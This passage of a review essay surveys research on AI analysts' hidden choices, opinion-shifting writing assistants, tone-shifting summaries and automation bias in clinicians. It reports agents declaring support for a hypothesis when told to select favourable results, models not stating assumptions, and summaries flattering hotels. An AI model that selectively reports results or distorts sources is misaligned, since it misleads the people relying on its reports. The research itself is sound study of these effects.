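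The constitution also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. That rule is aimed at deception. An assistant that ranks customers by revenue out of habit isn't trying to deceive anyone, but it may still leave the manager with a false impression.

Written guidance doesn't guarantee the behaviour. GPT-5.4 came out after OpenAI's 2025 announcement, yet in Wen and colleagues' study, when all the key details were missing, it neither asked for clarification nor stated an assumption in more than half of its runs on every benchmark. It was running inside another team's research software, which may have made it more likely to produce a report regardless.

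## Repeated analyses of one dataset: how unstated choices change the answer

A single analysis can't show how much its answer depends on the analyst's choices, so researchers give the same data and question to many analysts who work separately, then compare their conclusions. The first of these many-analyst studies used people, because AI agents could not yet analyse data by themselves.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn et al. (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. Estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of a red card, compared with light-skinned players', ranged from 11 per cent lower to nearly three times as high, with a median of 31 per cent higher. Each team had to decide which other factors to adjust for, and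 the 29 analyses used 21 different combinations. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor other researchers' ratings of their work explained the variation. Someone who read only one of these analyses would have found it competent and its conclusion clear, and would not have known that another competent team had reached a different one.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the football data and attributed most of the variation in results to an ambiguous research question, which the teams had interpreted differently. They argue that the results fall within a narrow range once the quantity to estimate is defined precisely.

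### Nearly 5,000 analyses by AI agents

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the design with AI agents and specified exactly which quantity to estimate. They used the football data and two other datasets. With data from a trial of AI help for programmers, the agents had to test whether the help made tasks take longer. With combined American election surveys going back to 1948, they had to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

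The agents ran on four models from 2025, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family. Each agent had one of five personas. The neutral one called for a rigorous analysis, a second added that the hypothesis was probably false, and a third added that it was probably true. The last two told the agent to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and one of them said in capital letters that this was the main goal.

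Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that did the analyses, also audited the transcript of every run under a separate prompt, checking for faults such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. Agents in the passing runs still disagreed about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and some found that television news had a positive effect while others found a negative one. The table shows some of the choices that differed between runs.

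| Dataset | Choices that differed |
|---|---|
| Football | Type of regression model, grouping of observations when calculating standard errors, treatment of rare events |
| Programming trial | How to model differences between developers, how to handle zeros, which covariates to include |
| Election surveys | Number of covariates, regression method, standard errors, whether to pool the survey years |

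Covariates are the other factors that an analysis adjusts for. Standard errors measure how uncertain an estimate is, so two agents that calculate them differently can find the same effect and still reach different conclusions about whether it is statistically significant.

### The spread under neutral instructions

Changing the persona from the sceptical one to the most insistent one raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 points in the programming trial. The audit reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

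Those figures are poor evidence about silent assumptions, because the person who wrote the prompt asked for a favourable answer. They matter more when the report's reader is someone else, since the most insistent prompt also included an instruction not to mention the purpose of the exercise. Agents that merely expected the hypothesis to be true or false differed only modestly.

Agents given neutral instructions also disagreed with each other. In the election data, their p-values, which determine whether a result counts as significant, varied widely, as did those of agents with every other persona.

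*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) measures the neutral spread more clearly because none of its agents had a persona. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of American shares. One of the six questions was how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew by 6.1 per cent a year, while agents that counted shares typically found that it fell by 4.6 per cent a year. Both can be right, because the price per share rose and fewer shares changed hands for more money. Like the manager's "top customers", "volume" has two sensible readings that lead to opposite answers.

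The choice of how to measure volume accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the agents' estimates. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that measured volume in the same way it spanned at most 0.25 points. Other questions left much less room for disagreement. On the gap between the prices that buyers and sellers quote, the Claude agents and a group of OpenAI's Codex agents had the same median, a fall of 6.2 per cent a year.

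The most common interpretation also depended on the model. Sixty of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of the 35 Codex agents. Someone who ran Codex several times would probably see consistent results and never learn that counting dollars gave a different answer. Repeated runs can reveal a model's default interpretation but may not reveal the ones it rarely uses.

After the agents reviewed each other's work in writing, 42 per cent of them changed their measure, but the spread stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five top-rated reports. On volume, 87 per cent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao plausibly interpret this as copying, since the agents had no analytical reason to switch in both directions.

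Smaller choices can also change the answer. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, asked six models to analyse records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. They wrote the instructions as a manager might for a junior analyst, and ran each combination of model, prompt style and randomness setting ten times. The instructions left open how to sort the records, what to do about missing values and which records to include. The estimates fell into distinct clusters, some positive and some negative. Most runs still showed no statistically significant relationship, but a few would have led a reader to believe there was one.

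### Why two studies of prior beliefs disagree

An assistant that knows a user's opinions might make different choices for that user. Two studies tested this and reached different conclusions, though both used the same survey data on whether immigration reduces public support for welfare.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told some agents that they favoured immigration and others that they opposed it. The agents told they favoured immigration tended to report that it increased support for welfare, while the others tended to report a decrease. The average gap between the two groups was 2.0 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, compared with 2.8 among human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao et al. shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, so the agents'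 choices could produce a disagreement even without a real effect in the data. Opposing beliefs also led agents to different results on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found no such effect. They told Claude Code and Codex agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, slightly away from the stated belief. The number of runs in which the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 out of 20 for Codex. Both increases are small enough to be chance. Claude Code seemed to include more countries and Codex seemed to build more elaborate models, but no single change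 in method was statistically detectable.

The designs differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Favouring immigration against opposing it | Opposing it against no stated belief |
| Statement of the belief | A paragraph, with a reminder in every round | One sentence |
| Order of work | Ten rounds, each after seeing earlier results | A written plan before any analysis |
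| Instruction about results | Trust your own judgement about which findings are credible | Do not tune results |
| Main measure | One result that the agent chose from 100 | The average of all the agent's results |

The most important difference is probably whether the agents could change their analysis after seeing results. In the study by Miao and colleagues, the two groups' results were almost identical in the first round and diverged as the agents reacted to their findings. For example, two agents with opposing beliefs each got a small negative estimate. One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate and planned further adjustments. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to commit to a plan before they saw any results, so they had less opportunity to react in this way.

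The choice of measure probably also matters. Miao and colleagues found that the result each agent finally chose fitted its belief better than its average result did. An average over everything an agent ran can't detect this selection. Comparing two opposing beliefs should also produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. The models differed too, although Miao and colleagues found a similar gap with Codex. A direct test would give the same agents the same beliefs, require a plan from only half of them, and record both the average and the chosen result.

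Alizadeh and colleagues also told some agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the number of runs that declared support rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Many of Claude Code's plans had no rule for deciding whether a set of estimates supported the hypothesis. Of the runs without such a rule, at least 10 of 12 declared support under this instruction, compared with 2 of 9 under neutral instructions. As with the manager's list, someone who checked the numbers would not learn how the agent had reached its conclusion.

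### Finding choices that a checklist misses

To study the choices in thousands of analyses, researchers need a list of them. Bertran and colleagues sorted choices into fixed categories, but in one set of 207 football analyses, a third of the 1,120 items they had extracted did not fit. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, built a tool that derives the list from the analyses instead:

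1. A language model divides each program into decisions and other lines, then links each decision to any passage in the written report that describes it.
2. It groups decisions that do the same thing under different names.
3. It asks whether one competent analyst could make two of these choices in the same program. If not, the tool treats them as rival answers to one question, which it calls a fork.
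4. A person reviews the uncertain cases and can correct the groups.

Balaji and colleagues applied the tool to 204 of the AI analyses and 19 by human teams. It found 317 forks, but only 17 were reached by at least a quarter of the analyses and drew real disagreement about what to do. The method for calculating standard errors was the choice most closely associated with the agents' verdicts, but it may not have caused them, because agents that differed on standard errors also differed in other ways.

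The map itself depends on choices made in building it. The number of forks varied from about 281 to 317 on identical input, although two independent builds both included all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached.

About 7 to 9 per cent of decisions appeared in the code but nowhere in the written report. This rate roughly doubled when a different model did the reading, so the estimate is imprecise. The rate may also be higher in ordinary use, because Bertran and colleagues had told their agents to document every methodological choice. Even a documented choice may not help the reader much, because a reader who sees which standard errors were used still won't know that another method would have changed the verdict.

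Some omissions change the numbers without changing the conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 figures from a published study of immigration and welfare. The publication omitted four choices, including how to treat the value that marked a person's income as not stated. When given the statistical model but not the original analysis code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1 per cent of the figures exactly but got the direction and significance right for more than 90 per cent.

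### Reporting a range of results

These studies show that an answer can depend on choices its reader never sees, but none measured whether a reader's beliefs changed. The closest evidence comes from Miao and colleagues, who showed summaries of 40 analyses to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics. Most reviewers found no major error in 31 of them, although the analyses came from agents with opposing beliefs. The reviewers were judging methods, so the result doesn't show what they would have believed about immigration. But it suggests that even an expert who sees one sound analysis may have no reason to suspect that another would give a different answer.

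Bertran and colleagues propose that AI-generated analyses come with the exact prompts and the range of results that other reasonable choices would give. Gao and Xiao tested one way to produce such a range. One agent lists the choices in a published study, another rejects the invalid ones, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. For ten papers from a management journal, the main result kept its direction and significance in none to 78 per cent of the valid alternatives, depending on the paper.

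In one paper, the conclusion held in 58 per cent of analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2 per cent of those that used another definition. Reporting these figures separately is more useful than giving an overall percentage, because readers can see which choice to think about.

Miao and colleagues instead calculate how unusual a reported result is among reasonable analyses of the same data. They call this the m-value:

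m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result as low or lower, share with a result as high or higher)

If 20 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, its m-value is 2 × 0.02, or 0.04. An m-value is like a p-value, except that the analysis varies instead of the data. Of the results that human teams had reported on immigration and welfare, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5 per cent expected from typical analyses. Miao and colleagues see this excess as a sign of selective reporting, especially among statistically significant results. Some of it could also be because about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

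A range can be too narrow if the agents all overlook the same options. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line, whereas 58 per cent of human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had measured relative changes. The range also depends on who lists the choices. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used one run per paper and one agent to rate the choices, and acknowledges that other agents might have produced different lists and outcomes.

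A range can also mislead when it combines answers to different questions. The median estimate for trading volume was growth of 5.8 per cent a year because so many of the Claude agents measured volume in dollars. That figure hides the fall in the number of shares traded. It would be better to report separate, labelled figures for dollars and shares.

Gao and Xiao's full procedure cost a median of $56 and took about three hours of agent time per paper. That is reasonable for research that may influence policy, but far too much for a list of customers. The manager's assistant could rank the accounts by revenue, orders and profit, and mention any ranking that changes who comes first.

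## Experiments on anchoring and opinion: how AI text moves the people who use it

Unlike the repeated analyses, experiments with AI writing assistants can measure changes in belief, because researchers control what the assistant suggests and then ask people for their opinions. They test whether AI text that leans one way changes the beliefs of the person using it, which is a late step in the chain of influence.

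In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people replied to an online post asking whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society in one group and bad in the other. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

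These results left some doubt about what had moved people. The researchers tested only one topic and asked people about their earlier opinions only after the writing task. They also could not separate the effect of writing with the assistant from the effect of reading new arguments.

### Slanted autocomplete on five political topics

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addressed all three problems in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group wrote alone. A second could press tab to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour testing. A third read a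 list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey in which the researchers had hidden the question about testing among unrelated ones.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who had written alone. The average would shift about that much if half of them moved one step, for example from "not sure" to the next answer. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information explains only part of the shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the rest to people working the biased views into their own essays.

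About 30 per cent of people accepted none of the suggested words, yet Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. This comparison is less reliable than the main one, because people chose whether to accept suggestions. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, the people who accepted nothing included more opponents of testing, which would make a shift in its favour harder to find.

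Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers asked its 1,097 participants for their opinions. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while those who wrote alone did not.

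According to Science News, about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. Jakesch and colleagues had found that 30 per cent of people who disagreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with only 10 per cent of those who agreed. By the same logic, a manager who already thinks about customers in terms of profit might question a revenue ranking, while a new employee with no view on the matter probably wouldn't.

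### From recalling ideas to judging suggestions

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked at how this influence works. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then immediately replayed each session, pausing it to ask what the writer had been thinking. The accounts suggest a sequence of three steps:

1. **Attention capture.** A suggestion appears while the writer is pausing to think, and the writer stops thinking and reads it. As one person said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."
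2. **Inclusion by agreement.** The writer decides whether to keep the suggestion, and the standard is low. Many people accepted a sentence because it was well written and didn't contradict them, even if they would have made a different point.
3. **Personalisation.** The writer rewords the sentence or adds an experience of their own, but usually keeps the idea.

The writer thus asks "Do I agree with this suggestion?" instead of "What do I think about this?" One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". The essay ended up covering fake news and harassment, which the writer had not planned to discuss. The manager could likewise accept a correct revenue ranking without considering what she meant by "top".

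Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. But they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them, and rejecting a suggestion didn't always end its influence. Two people who disagreed with their assistant said they wanted to argue against its points, so it still helped set the topic. Others came to trust the assistant so much that they accepted its sentences without reading to the end.

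Bhat and colleagues then analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. On average, people with an assistant took 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, perhaps because they spent much of the time judging suggestions. They also wrote more about the topics the assistant suggested most often. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 per cent of the text in essays written with it.

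The odds of a topic appearing in an essay were roughly four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. For text that people had typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Both figures probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about addiction. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable, and it also shows people's topics moving towards those of their assistant.

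### What ordinary assistants do to opinions

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that nobody had set up to favour a view. Across three studies, 2,939 people in Britain wrote about political proposals, and 11,091 others read the results without knowing who or what had written them. In the main study, each writer rated their agreement with a proposal, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion.

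Readers formed a different impression of the same person from the AI-assisted paragraph. The table shows some of the changes and how acceptable writers said they would find each one, both on scales from 0 to 100.

| How the writer or text came across | Change with AI | Acceptability to writers |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
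| More extreme in political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also seemed more confident, more optimistic, less angry and better educated. All three models changed readers' impressions in the same direction on almost every scale, so they had a consistent default that nobody had asked for. They also made writers seem more alike. People whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained far more apparent confidence than people who already sounded sure.

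The size of the changes depended on what the writer gave the model. Across the 20 numerical scales, readers' ratings moved by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's agreement score, and by 4.8 to 6.0 points when it had a full paragraph to rewrite or improve. One would expect larger changes from an underspecified request, because the model has to fill in more. However, the changes were almost as large (10.2 points) when the model had the writer's reasons as bullet points.

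Writers edited only 23 per cent of the AI's paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and about half the time they said this was because it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own, so they weren't just saving themselves work.

Writers kept text that made them seem more extreme partly because the same qualities made them seem more confident and clear, which they liked. Röttger and colleagues tested this by having the system generate several paragraphs and pick the one whose apparent stance was predicted to be closest to the writer's own. This cut the unwanted effect from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the paragraphs also seemed less confident and clear, and writers' preference for the AI's version fell from 59 to 49 per cent. A developer who wants people to like its assistant therefore has little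 reason to make this change.

The study shows that people will endorse a version of their opinion that gives strangers a different impression, but it didn't test whether the writers' own beliefs changed. Such versions could affect the strangers who read them. In follow-up experiments, AI-assisted paragraphs led readers to entrust the writer with 1.6 pence more out of 20, and moved readers' opinions by 1.4 points more out of 100, than human-written ones did. Both effects were larger for paragraphs where the AI had changed readers' impressions most. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion itself causes the effects. But the AI may have changed impressions most where the writer's own paragraph was weak and therefore easier to improve on.

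### Why warnings did little

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help because so few people in their first experiment had noticed the slant. In the second, they told some people that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift; "nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

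Röttger and colleagues tested more specific warnings, which worked no better. Writers had to acknowledge a message before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the AI's version and their own. For some, the message said that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme, the effect the writers disliked. None of the messages reliably changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

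The experiments weren't designed to explain why, but Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift itself. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, they may infer their opinions from what they have written, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. Any of these would be hard to counter with a warning about the assistant, because by the time people state their opinion, the argument is in their own essay or memory, and distrusting the assistant doesn't remove it.

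These warnings also didn't point to anything specific in the text. A writer who learns that AI tends to make opinions sound more extreme still has to judge whether a particular paragraph does so, without knowing how it reads to a stranger. So Röttger and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers kept the text.

The failed warnings therefore suggest that the standard notice that AI can make mistakes may not work either, but they reveal little about stated assumptions, because a stated assumption names a particular choice. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether a warning would work if it appeared beside each biased suggestion.

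Naaman told Science News that he writes down his thoughts before turning to AI. This precaution makes sense if the harm comes from interrupting people before they have worked out what they think. But it may not be enough, since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study had all done the same and still mostly preferred the AI's version.

### First drafts and first impressions

Anchoring on the first draft could explain why people change AI text so little. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that people with AI suggestions made fewer edits than people writing alone, and that about 28 to 30 per cent of their final text came from the AI. When the suggestions imitated the writer's style, people accepted about five percentage points more of them and felt more ownership of the text. However, few edits are weak evidence of anchoring, because a good draft needs little editing. A better test would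 vary what people see first and measure the effect on their final text.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues came closer to this in *First Impressions* (2026), using AI summaries of Amazon reviews. They asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog lead, a changing table and bin bags for a friend. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgements, for example changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use".

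Their estimates imply that a summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after. Negative summaries accounted for most of this effect. A negative summary shown first lowered the rating by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised it by about 0.3, perhaps because the product's own description had already made people favourable. The customer reviews had about the same effect whether they came before or after the summary. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

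Wang and colleagues interpret the effect of order as anchoring. But their test compares how far ratings moved when each source appeared, not the final ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the summary's influence remained after people read the reviews. Reading the reviews may largely undo that influence. On a real shopping page, though, many people would stop after the summary, and the manager has even less reason to look further once she has her list.

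People also misjudged what had influenced their ratings. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 16 per cent of cases, but it influenced their ratings more than the reviews did in 27 to 28 per cent. Many were already sceptical of AI, so warning them to be sceptical would have added little.

### Summaries that change the tone of their source

The Amazon experiment used summaries that people had deliberately altered. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change the tone on their own. Four small or older models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews, and another model classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's classification differed from the original's in about 22 per cent of cases. For the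 Amazon reviews, it differed in 14.5 to 16 per cent of cases with three of the models and in 34.5 per cent with the fourth, Phi-3-mini.

A later version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) added a test with people. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the originals. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62 per cent.

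That difference is so large partly because the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the paper, only 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of the Amazon summaries went from negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. The experiment therefore shows how much a reversed summary can affect a reader, but not how AI summaries affect shoppers on average.

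The direction of the change also seems to depend on the product. *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries of hotel reviews made hotels sound better than the reviews themselves did, especially poor hotels and those with few reviews. Someone who used such summaries to choose hotels would see errors that mostly favored the hotels, and would get the least accurate picture of the ones most worth avoiding.

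Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI summaries led people to see polarised social media discussions as balanced. Showing the percentage of commenters who agreed made readers more likely to go along with the majority.

### From slanted text to default readings

The autocomplete experiments are the strongest evidence here that AI text can change beliefs, but they are also the least like a silent assumption, because the researchers picked a side and made the model stick to it. While preparing their assistant, Jakesch and colleagues found that it followed writers who argued strongly for the other side, so they added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete would probably support such writers' views.

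Autocomplete also interrupts people repeatedly while they are forming a view. The manager receives one finished list, which is more like the static arguments that had a weaker effect in the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Bhat and colleagues likewise say that their findings apply most strongly to assistants that offer opinions, although interruptions may work much the same way with neutral ones.

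The evidence on text that nobody slanted is more limited. The assistants in Röttger and colleagues' study shifted readers' impressions of the writer in a consistent direction, but the researchers did not measure the writer's own beliefs. Yale sociologist Daniel Karell and his collaborators studied a more everyday case, people asking a chatbot about historical events. According to PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, the answers can affect political opinions.

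The cumulative effect depends on how consistently the default readings lean in one direction. Suppose each answer moved a user by half a point, which is generous for a single answer, and the movements added together. If 60 per cent of the answers leaned one way and 40 per cent the other, the average movement would be 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.1 points per answer. If 95 per cent leaned the same way, it would be 0.45 points.

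An assistant can also interpret a request the same way every time without favouring an opinion, as when it ranks the manager's customers by revenue. None of these experiments measured whether such an interpretation changes what people take a phrase like "top customer" to mean. To find out, researchers could give one group of managers a revenue ranking and another a profit ranking in answer to the same vague request, then ask both groups to describe a good customer in their own words.

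## Experiments on automation bias: how often people accept wrong advice

The manager knows her business well enough to see that Alder, the least profitable of her three largest customers, is a poor choice for a discount. But she may not object when the assistant lists Alder first. Researchers study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, by giving people wrong advice on questions they could answer themselves. Much of the controlled evidence comes from medicine, because researchers there know the right diagnosis, can plant a wrong one and can count how many doctors follow it.

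### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something the machine didn't flag (an error of omission). A silent assumption mainly produces errors of omission, because the manager's list contains no false statement for her to reject. If she then gives Alder the discount, the cause is something the answer left out, even though acting on a wrong list looks like an error of commission. If the list is labeled "ranked by revenue", she has a specific choice to accept or reject, and accepting it when she meant profit would be an error of commission.

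Most experiments plant wrong advice, so they test errors of commission, and there is less evidence on errors of omission. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, although the cancers were equally visible both times. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

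Those readers expected the AI to flag cancers, so they were reassured when it flagged nothing. Similarly, when an assistant states only some of its assumptions, users may think it made no others.

### Radiologists with a simulated AI

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram and presented it as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

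The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The last two columns give the overall accuracy, calculated from those results, if 30 per cent of suggestions were wrong, as in the main part of the test, or if 2 per cent were. The 2 per cent figure is invented to represent a more reliable system.

| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Overall, 30% wrong | Overall, 2% wrong |
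|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 62 | 79 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 | 64 | 80 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 71 | 82 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have learned which of its radiologists were vulnerable to wrong suggestions.

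The drop in accuracy may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram and the experiment therefore compares wrong suggestions with right ones. If the right suggestions raised accuracy, the harm compared with having no AI is smaller than the drop shown in the table. Sánchez also points out that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

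A lower error rate would reduce the total harm, as the last column shows, but it might not make people better at catching each error. Radiologists who often see a system fail have reason to become wary of it. If it failed only once in 50 cases, they might accept that error more readily.

### Physicians and nurses with AI advice

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which could make their errors more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers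 had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians with the altered recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others. These averages appear to include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, physicians with the altered recommendations made the correct first choice in about 62 per cent of the other three. Only about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

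Training did not make these physicians immune to automation bias. The trial can't show whether training reduced the bias, because every participant had been trained. Like the mammogram experiment, the trial had no group without AI.

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) did include such a comparison. The researchers asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened and damaged by moisture). Participants first worked alone and then with recommendations based on an image-recognition network, some correct and some incorrect.

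A correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of being right to about 91 per cent. An incorrect recommendation reduced accuracy by a corresponding amount. Overall, introducing the AI made no clear difference because the gains and losses offset each other.

People who had done well without AI, and those with more experience, were more accurate. Their stated trust in AI had no significant effect. This fits the results of *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which the participants, mostly nurses, trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. So asking the manager whether she trusts her assistant might reveal little about whether she checks its lists.

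### How the effect varies with the task

Wrong advice doesn't always have such a large effect. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants with or without a recommendation. Their choices matched the experts' 35.7 per cent of the time without a recommendation, 29.9 per cent with a wrong one and 38.4 per cent with a right one. The improvement from right recommendations over none was not significant. The gap between right and wrong advice was under 9 points, compared with 60 points for the inexperienced radiologists.

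Specialists may also rely on AI less. The nurse study contrasts its results with those of Küper, in which 223 dermatologists (a different group from the 223 people who judged wounds) classified images of skin lesions. The dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice, but relied mostly on their own judgment. Kücking (2024) reports that non-specialists have the most to gain from decision support but are also the most susceptible to automation bias.

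Accepting advice is often the right decision. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before and after seeing an AI's answer. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 79 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent of those final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected the AI's answer, they were correct only 32 per cent of the time. Across all 1,300 assessments, AI support corrected 384 errors and introduced 46. A clinician who always followed this AI would have done well, and people learn to stop checking advice when following it keeps working.

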